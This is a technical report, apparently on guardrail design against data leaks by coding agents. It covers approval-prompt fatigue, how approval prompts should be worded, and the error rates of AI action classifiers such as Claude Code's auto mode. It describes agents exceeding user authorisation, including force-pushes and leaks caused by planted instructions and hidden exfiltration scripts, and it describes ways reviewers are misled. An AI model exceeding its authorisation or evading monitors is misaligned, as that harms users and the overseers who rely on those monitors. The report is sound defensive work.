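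The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate of 13.6%. With 1,053 testers, the overall rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had already answered 50 prompts, or whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to see it late, some of the fall would be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

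The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A filter's designer needs to know how often people refuse the dangerous ones, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

People refused far more often in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time.

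Several differences probably explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The session had only 18 prompts, so participants couldn't get as tired as a tester who had answered 50. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants regular reasons to say no. In real work, a leak may come once in thousands of calls, and a reviewer who never sees one has little reason to keep checking.

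### Warnings before agents

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Researchers studied how people respond to browser and phone dialogs long before agents began asking for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people habitually accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

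The closest precedent for a guardrail plugin comes from a software company that its researchers call XTech. Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022), in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, studied a tool that scans code whenever a developer uploads it to the company's shared repositories. If the tool finds a possible secret, it rejects the upload. The developer can then remove the secret, abandon the upload, or override the warning by adding a special string to the upload's description or to a file. These are the responses to about 142,000 warnings between June 2019 and May 2020:

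| Response | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Removed the suspected secret | 26.2% |
| Abandoned the file or upload | 22.4% |
| Overrode the warning once | 44.2% |
| Overrode it permanently | 7.2% |

Developers overrode 51.4% of the warnings. Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues surveyed 451 developers who had done so in the previous seven days, and 113 replied. Half of the respondents blamed the tool, with 44% saying that the string was not a real credential and 6% saying that it had already been in the code. The 6% aren't false positives in the usual sense, because an old secret is still a secret. But 9 of the 15 developers who wrote their own answer also described harmless strings, such as test data and placeholders, so about half of the respondents reported false positives.

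Many of the others knew that the secret was real, so more accurate patterns would not have prevented their overrides. Sixteen developers (14%) said they would not remove it, usually because it didn't belong to a production system or protected nothing of much value. Another 16 had already removed it, and 9 intended to. The most common reason those nine gave for waiting was that they didn't know what to use instead. Others had a deadline, had tried and found it too difficult, or feared breaking another team's service.

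These numbers suggest that developers acted on roughly 50% to 65% of correct warnings, assuming that half of the overridden warnings were correct and that every string developers removed was a real secret. Under those assumptions, developers overrode a correct warning in about 26% of all cases and removed a secret in another 26%. The estimate is about 50% if none of the abandoned uploads contained a secret, and about 65% if all of them did. Some developers probably removed harmless strings just to get their upload accepted, which would lower both estimates.

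Even so, this is several times the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. XTech's warning flagged a particular string in the developer's own code as looking like a secret. The upload also stayed blocked unless the developer overrode it, whereas approving an agent's command takes one click.

### Multiplying recall by the refusal rate

A filter that asks for confirmation stops a leak only if it flags the call and the user then refuses:

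`share of leaks stopped = recall × refusal rate`

The strict Filter A from the earlier example has a recall of 88% and raises about 204 alarms a day, while the lenient Filter B has a recall of 50% and raises about 12. Suppose Filter A's many prompts tire its users until they refuse only 5% of leaks, as the testers did late in a session, while Filter B's users stay alert and refuse 17%.

| | Fresh user (refuses 17%) | Tired user (refuses 5%) | Filter blocks without asking |
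|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A, recall 88% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 88% |
| Filter B, recall 50% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

Filter A, the stricter filter, flags 88% of leaks, but a tired user refuses only 5% of those, so 4.4% of all leaks are stopped (0.88 × 0.05). Filter B flags 50% of leaks and a fresh user refuses 17% of those, which stops 8.5% (0.50 × 0.17), about twice as many. To match that, Filter A's users would have to refuse at least 9.7% of the leaks they were asked about.

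The effect is much larger in the last column. With either filter, asking the user instead of blocking loses most of the protection. At $5,000 per leak and five leaks a day, Filter A with tired users would leave about $23,900 a day in losses, while blocking would cost $3,400 a day, including the work it interrupts.

The most important assumption in comparing the two filters is that Filter A sends each user enough prompts to tire them. If 100 users shared the prompts, they might not tire, and Filter A would stop 15.0% of leaks, more than Filter B. If the agent software already asks for permission dozens of times a day, Filter B's users will tire too, and Filter B will stop only 2.5% of leaks. A plugin's designer therefore has to count all the prompts a user receives, including those from other software.

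Multiplying the two rates also assumes that users are as likely to refuse the leaks that the filter catches as the ones it misses. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers refused the commands that the classifier blocked almost three times as often as those it missed. Multiplying 89.0% by 13.6% gives 12.1%, which is close to the actual share that both stopped, 13.0%, only because the classifier missed so few. The error could be larger for a filter that misses half the leaks. Finally, the calculation assumes that a refusal stops the leak, although the agent may try to send the same data another way.

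The refusal rates are the weakest part of this estimate because they come from prompts that gave no hint of danger. Users may refuse more leaks if the prompt names the secret and its destination. If they refused half of the leaks they were asked about, as XTech's developers may have done, Filter A would stop 44% of leaks and Filter B 25%. The stricter filter would then be the better choice, provided that its false alarms didn't tire users into approving leaks.

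*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same trade-off without human participants. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts. Each further prompt lowers the share caught by 2 percentage points, to 60% by the 45th prompt and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this model to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the guard asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, including some that ran without a prompt. The best share to ask about depended on how many prompts the reviewer could answer before tiring. For a reviewer who could answer 50, it was 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through. As Turan acknowledges, the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet measured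 such a curve for people reviewing agents in real work.

### When to ask

The plugin should prompt the user only when the right answer depends on information that the user has and the filter lacks. If a call would send a private key to an unknown server, the plugin should block it without a prompt. An exact rule can allow calls that send an internal token to the company's own status server. The plugin should prompt the user in doubtful cases, such as an email that contains a customer's phone number and is going to a new address.

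Users do not reliably make this division when the choice is left to them. A second group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about under these rules. Overall, this group stopped 39.6% of out-of-bounds actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on each action individually.

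| Action beyond the task | Approved when every action had a prompt | Approved under the user's own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |

Part of the difference comes from who received the prompts. The people most opposed to an action could choose "never", which took them out of the last column. But counting everyone in the group, 17 of 35 (49%) let the assistant read their bank transactions, which is still more than 35.3%. The study had only one short session, with no real money or messages. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

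For private data, choosing "never" would have stopped every out-of-bounds action and none of the necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Yan counted 56 cases in which participants were prompted about something they had earlier said the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24 of them. Salerno and colleagues found that 61.7% of practitioners say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. An administrator who blocks such access by default is therefore enforcing a limit that most users say they want but may not enforce themselves when a prompt appears in the middle of a task.

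The plugin should treat an unanswered prompt as a refusal, because an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode prompts the user after repeated blocks, but ends the process if it is running without an interface.

### What the prompt should show

The best evidence on how to word an approval prompt comes from Hossain and colleagues, who tested four versions on 80 volunteers. Each participant used one version and judged 12 requests, half malicious. In a typical malicious case, the user has asked the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look correct.

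| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The above and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The above, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

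The last version described what would happen if the user approved, for example that an attachment taken from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor, and linked that description to the earlier steps that supported it. It did not label the request as a violation.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information gave a further reduction of 7.9 points after adjustment, but this could be chance, because the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each version had only 20 participants, and all of them saw far more malicious requests than a real user would. The consequence statement also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, both detailed versions led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

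For a plugin that filters personal data, a prompt along these lines would follow the evidence. Suppose the user asked for a delivery schedule to go to Maria Lopez, and the agent has put customers' phone numbers in the email:

```
Send 12 customer phone numbers to maria.lopez@example.com?

The numbers are in the body of the email and also appear in customers.csv.
Your request was: "Send Maria the delivery schedule."

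[Don't send]    [Send without the numbers]    [Send this once]
```

The plugin can find the source by comparing the numbers with earlier tool results. It should write the confirmation prompt from the actual arguments, because the agent's description may be mistaken or, after a planted instruction, deliberately misleading. If the data is a secret, the prompt should name its type and show at most the last few characters, so that the whole secret doesn't appear on the screen and in the logs. A pattern filter can't write a useful prompt for data it didn't detect. For the invoice file, it would need a record of where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a separate monitor to keep such a record.

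Requests to read files need particular care. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to approve read-only access. Reading a `.env` file changes nothing on the computer, but it gives the model every key in the file. The prompt should therefore say that the model will receive the keys in the file. Changes to files are easier to judge if the prompt shows them in a diff. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs are less likely to approve access to secrets and sensitive data without close review, though this may be because careful developers check both diffs and access requests.

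A detailed prompt takes about twice as long to answer as a short one, so it is practical only if prompts are rare. At 33 seconds each, Filter A's 204 daily prompts would take almost two hours to answer, while Filter B's roughly 12 would take about seven minutes.

### What the buttons should do

The easiest button to press should be the one that doesn't send the data. At XTech, an upload stayed blocked until the developer deliberately overrode the warning. Developers still overrode about half the warnings, so the extra step isn't much of an obstacle to someone with a good reason. Nobody has tested how much difference the same step would make in an agent's confirmation prompts.

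A prompt should also offer a safe way to complete the task. XTech's developers often overrode correct warnings because they didn't know an alternative, and removing a secret took them 6.6 attempts on average. For an email, the alternative can be a "Send without the numbers" button, and for an API key, a button that replaces the key with a reference to a stored credential.

A "don't ask again" option is riskier, since one click can undo the protection for every later call. If a plugin offers such a rule at all, the rule should cover only one type of data, one tool and one recipient, and it should expire. Yan suggests that the software also propose a narrow rule after the user has repeatedly approved the same thing. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Both could be right, so a cautious design would propose the rule outside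 the prompt, when the user isn't busy, and list the past approvals it is based on.

Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, which would go ahead unless the user cancelled them. This is a bad fit for preventing leaks, because sending data is rarely reversible and a user who is looking elsewhere would approve it by default. Refusing the action when the countdown ends would be safer.

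The user also needs more than one way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. Without this distinction, if the user refuses to email the phone numbers, the agent may put them in a shared document instead. After a refusal, the plugin can tell the agent not to send the data by any route and block the same numbers in all later calls in that session.

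### After the user approves

An approval should cover only the call the user saw. Hossain and colleagues' design ties the approval to the call's exact arguments and checks them again if they change. Otherwise, another plugin or the agent itself could change the recipient after the user approves the call but before it runs.

There should also be a later check on what users approve. XTech scans its repositories again so that someone can replace the real secrets that developers let through. Similarly, a company that uses a guardrail plugin can have its security staff review what users approved sending and replace any key that went to the wrong place. The staff may only need to talk to a few users. At XTech, 20% of the developers who received warnings accounted for 85% of the suspected secrets that got through, possibly because their projects triggered more false alarms or relied on old code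 full of credentials.

A company can only learn its own users' refusal rate by measuring it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a human overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Anthropic's experiment shows how a company can test its own users. The company occasionally replaces the text of a real prompt with a request to send a fake secret to a stranger, and makes sure that approving it has no effect. The planted prompts should be rare because each one adds to the user's load. If users refuse 10 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is accurate enough to decide whether the plugin should ask or block.

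## Adding a model that judges context

A context check is a language model that judges a flagged string or an action by its surroundings, purpose and destination. It can handle some decisions that patterns get wrong, without giving users more approval prompts, which they already accept too readily. Some context checks only decide whether a string that looks like a secret is one, while others decide whether the agent should take an action.

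### Checking whether a match is a real secret

GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a context check that the company added to its scanner for uploaded code. A detector first picks out candidates, including passwords with no known format. A language model then examines how the code uses each one. A value is probably a secret if the program stores it in a variable and later puts it in an authentication header or passes it to a database client, but probably not if it is a random identifier that the program never uses to log in. GitHub gives the model only a few such clues, because whole files add noise, delay and cost.

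GitHub tested the check on alerts that customers had confirmed as false positives, and it removed 75.76% of them. The post describes the sample as "hundreds" of alerts in one place and 1,500 in another. The sample can't have been exactly 1,500, because removing 1,136 alerts would give 75.73% and removing 1,137 would give 75.80%.

More seriously, the post has no matching figure for recall. Every alert in the sample was false, so a model that dismissed everything would have scored 100%. GitHub writes that detection stayed strong but doesn't say how many real secrets the model dismissed.

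Wrongly dismissing even a small share of real leaks would cancel the check's savings. The strict Filter A from the earlier example raises about 200 false alarms and catches 4.4 leaks a day. At $2 per false block, removing 75.76% of the false alarms saves about $303 a day. At $5,000 per leak, missing all 4.4 leaks would cost $22,000 a day, so the check saves money only if it wrongly dismisses less than about 1.4% of them.

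*Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does report recall for a similar system. TruffleHog finds the candidates, and GPT-4o then examines each string, the surrounding text and the places in the project that use it. On 97 candidates, the published percentages fit a system that kept 53 of 56 real secrets and dismissed 39 of 41 harmless strings, though the paper gives the totals as 57 and 40. On the fitted counts, the system wrongly dismissed 5.4% of the real secrets, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 15%. Added to Filter A, a check with these error rates would save about $380 a day in false blocks but let through leaks costing about $1,180.

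Argus classified 74 of the 97 candidates correctly from the string alone, 75 with the surrounding text, and 92 when it could also follow references to other files to see where the project used the string. But GitHub found that clues from a single file were usually enough. A plugin that checks a `curl` command may have no file to examine, so it would probably do worse than either system.

Even knowing for certain that a string is a real secret doesn't settle whether to block the call, because the server receiving it may need it. A model has to judge the whole action to decide that.

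### How auto mode reviews an action

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is such a model. In current versions, Anthropic makes auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Suppose the user has asked for a report on a failed build, and the agent writes the `curl` command that sends `$STATUS_TOKEN` to the status server. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order of the checks:

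1. Claude Code applies the fixed permission rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the command run. Claude Code ignores broad allow rules such as `Bash(python*)` in this mode.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review, apart from a few protected paths. The `curl` command is neither, so it goes to the classifier.
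3. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads.
4. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs.
5. If the first stage blocks the command, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons about it before it decides. This second decision stands.

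Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, because an agent that has wrongly justified a bad action could otherwise mislead the classifier too, for instance by writing that the user had already approved it. Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If the agent follows a web page's instruction to post its `.env` file to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it does receive the command, which contains an address the user never mentioned.

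Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

However, the classifier can't check where data came from. If an agent writes twelve phone numbers into an email, the classifier receives the numbers but not the customer file they came from. Claude Code lets a hook that runs after a tool call attach a note for the classifier in a field called `classifierContext`, so a guardrail plugin that finds personal data in a file could report what kind it is. The plugin should write the note in fixed wording and copy nothing from the file, because copied text could carry planted instructions to the classifier.

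When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal and can try another approach. In most sessions, the refusal is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". An agent under an attacker's influence can't learn anything about the rules from this text, but a well-behaved agent gets less help finding a safe alternative. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

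According to the later documentation, Claude Code no longer ends the process after repeated blocks in a session without a user. The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working, so an agent left running overnight can keep trying variations of that action. A company that runs such agents should set its own limit on the number of blocks.

### What the second stage gives up

In March 2026, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates for each stage. It tested the classifier on real tool calls from its staff, real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised, and synthetic leaks. The synthetic leaks, many of them disguised, included sensitive data posted to websites, code pushed to untrusted repositories and credentials in web addresses.

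| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Leak missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage blocked, and either keeps or lifts each block. It can therefore remove false alarms but cannot catch leaks that the first stage missed. It released about 810 of the roughly 850 harmless calls that the first stage had blocked, but also 39 of the 982 leaks that the first stage had caught.

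In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes a change to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. A classifier that has room to reason can produce such justifications. The second stage probably released so few leaks because a leak to a stranger's server, unlike most overeager actions, has no connection to what the user asked for.

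The 17% comes from 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

At the same costs as before, with 10,000 calls a day, 5 of them leaks, the first stage alone would cost about $2,150 a day, including $1,700 from false blocks. Both stages together would cost about $1,505, including $1,425 from missed leaks. The second stage therefore saves money at $5,000 per leak, but not if a leak costs more than about $8,300. A company with very sensitive data may prefer to keep every block from the cautious first stage, at least for tools that send data out.

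### Rules about destinations and data

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier explicit rules about which kinds of data may go where. The classifier now also takes into account whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent pushes to it, since the same push can be routine work or a leak depending on the repository. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To do so, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

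By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories configured for it when the session started. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to add more in ordinary prose. For the examples in this report, the settings might look like this:

```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "environment": [
      "$defaults",
      "Trusted internal domains: status.example.com, for build reports",
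      "Sensitive data locations & audiences: customers.csv, support staff only"
    ],
    "hard_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Never put payment card numbers in an email"
    ]
  }
}
```

The entry `"$defaults"` keeps the built-in rules. Leaving it out of `hard_deny` deletes the built-in rule against sending data out, so someone could accidentally remove the most important prohibition while adding another. Rules under `hard_deny` have no exceptions, but a specific request from the user can override rules under `soft_deny`. Claude Code ignores `autoMode` settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions.

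Several of the built-in rules cover leaks that patterns can't match. For example, one requires the classifier to block sensitive details in a message to other people unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. This rule could stop the email about closing the Leeds office. But the classifier must first infer that the closure is confidential, using only the user's messages, the agent's calls and the settings. Writing down which data is sensitive and who may receive it therefore helps. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) likewise found that models check permissions better when someone has stated what the agent may do.

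Anthropic added some of this context after a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to send data out, into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

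The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless calls, as classifiers that catch more usually do. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5.7%, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Results from researchers outside Anthropic are much less favourable, partly because they chose harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far. Edits to project files, which skip the classifier, made up 36.8% of the changes. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier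 still missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

These figures don't apply to ordinary use, and they date from April 2026, before the new rules. Unreviewed edits remain a leak risk, though, because an agent can write a secret into a project file that the classifier doesn't check, and that file may later become part of a website or public package. The classifier should catch the upload, but a hook on file writes can catch the secret earlier.

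In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which naively carrying out a reasonable request would leak, delete or expose something. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. In another set of tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly destroyed files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of those tasks with auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval step.

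The comparison is imperfect because the classifier ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna instead of an Anthropic model, and the agents without approval ran in different software. Still, there is good reason to expect trouble with hidden behaviour. In one task, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project. The script read the `.env` file and tried to send it out, but nothing in the request or the command showed this.

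Wu, Chen and colleagues built an alternative called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. Caper records which files the command changed, whether it read any credentials and where it tried to connect. A model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request, and if it rejects the command, Caper restores the copy. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. The standalone version blocked only 1.0% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones, compared with 61.8% for the same model without the record of effects.

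This experiment also supports Anthropic's decision to withhold material. Caper's model let harm through in 1.0% of the hidden-tool tasks when it was given only the command and the record of effects, and in 7.8% when it was also given the full conversation. However, Caper covers only shell commands, and a program that detects it is running in the isolated copy could act harmlessly there and leak data later.

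A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs had a more favourable result. It tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the models themselves, so the test provides very little evidence of how well the classifier works. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about such attacks, wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that the problem was solved.

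Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. However, people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain part of the difference.

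### Reviewers in competing products

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, but it reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

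In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that differs from Anthropic's in what it can read. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the messages that the agent shows to the user, and it can occasionally look things up itself. This lets it trace where data came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do, but also exposes it to planted instructions and the agent's justifications for its actions. Nobody has published a fair comparison of the two. Wu, Chen and colleagues left OpenAI's Codex out of their tests because its sandbox would have kept most of the test cases from reaching the reviewer.

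Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, copies Anthropic's two stages. Deny rules block an action before it reaches the classifier, according to the agent's manual, *Auto Mode*.

### What a context check costs

Each check by a model adds a delay. A pattern filter takes far less than a second, but in Wu, Chen and colleagues' tests, a model without Caper's record of effects took a median of 3.3 seconds to decide, and more than 11 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases. An agent that needs 200 such decisions would spend about 11 minutes waiting. Auto mode reduces the delay by skipping reads and project edits, and by giving a one-word answer in most other cases.

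Each check costs little, but a company whose agents make millions of calls would notice the expense. Wu, Chen and colleagues paid 1.7 cents per task for approvals without the record of effects, and Wang and colleagues paid about 2.3 cents per candidate. Anthropic has stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier, but its use still counted toward usage on Enterprise plans and API accounts, according to the company's documentation from September 2026.

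A context check can also leak the data it inspects. Anthropic's classifier creates little new exposure when the agent already runs on Anthropic's models, because Anthropic has already received the text. But a plugin that uses another company's model to check whether a string is a live key sends that company the key. The plugin can avoid this by masking the value and sending only its type, its length, the name of the argument and the destination. Caper's record, for example, gives the type of credential without its value. Alternatively, the company using the plugin can run a model on its own machines, such as the small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on SecretBench.

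A model's mistakes are difficult to predict, which is its hardest drawback to manage. A pattern that misses keys ending in a hyphen misses them every time, so someone can find the fault, fix it and test the repair. But a model may judge the same call differently after a change in wording, or on a second attempt. An attacker can also exploit the model's reliance on context, for instance by adding a comment saying that a live key is only test data.

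The model can change even if the company relying on it does nothing. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Sonnet 5 by September, and Anthropic can switch the model from its own servers. Limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", are also unreliable. The classifier treats that message as a reason to block, but the limit disappears if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. A tester should therefore run each planted leak several times and repeat the test regularly, even if nobody has updated the agent.

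### An order of checks

The evidence supports putting fixed rules first and using a model only for the cases they leave open:

1. The plugin's hook blocks secrets that no tool call should contain, such as private keys, and provider keys on their way to any server that isn't on a list.
2. An exact rule allows known uses, such as a report with the internal token to the status server. For a call with no match, the hook returns no decision instead of "allow", so that the later checks still run.
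3. A context check examines matches from noisy rules, such as 32 hexadecimal digits with no prefix, and may release them.
4. A classifier reviews every remaining call that can send data or run code, including calls in which no pattern matched anything.
5. The user decides the few cases that depend on something only the user knows.

A sandbox and a credential proxy should limit the damage underneath all of this, since every one of these checks will sometimes be wrong.

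The model that judges context should not override precise patterns, because these patterns raise few false alarms and the model may dismiss real secrets. Uber's hook flagged 206 real credentials and 6 harmless strings. A model that dismissed 5.4% of real secrets, as Argus did, would have released about 11 of those credentials while removing at most 6 false alarms.

Fixed rules should also decide which servers may receive each credential, as they do in a credential proxy, and whether the plugin, its settings or the list of approved recipients may be changed. If a model made that second decision, an agent that persuaded it to approve a change could switch off the other checks. A fixed rule also has to determine what happens when the model returns no answer. Claude Code then denies the action.

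In Claude Code, rules about secrets have to be in a hook. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that the built-in permission rules can block a command, a file path or a domain, but can't enforce an instruction like "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect content. Writing that instruction in `CLAUDE.md` reaches both the agent and the classifier, but leaves the decision to them.
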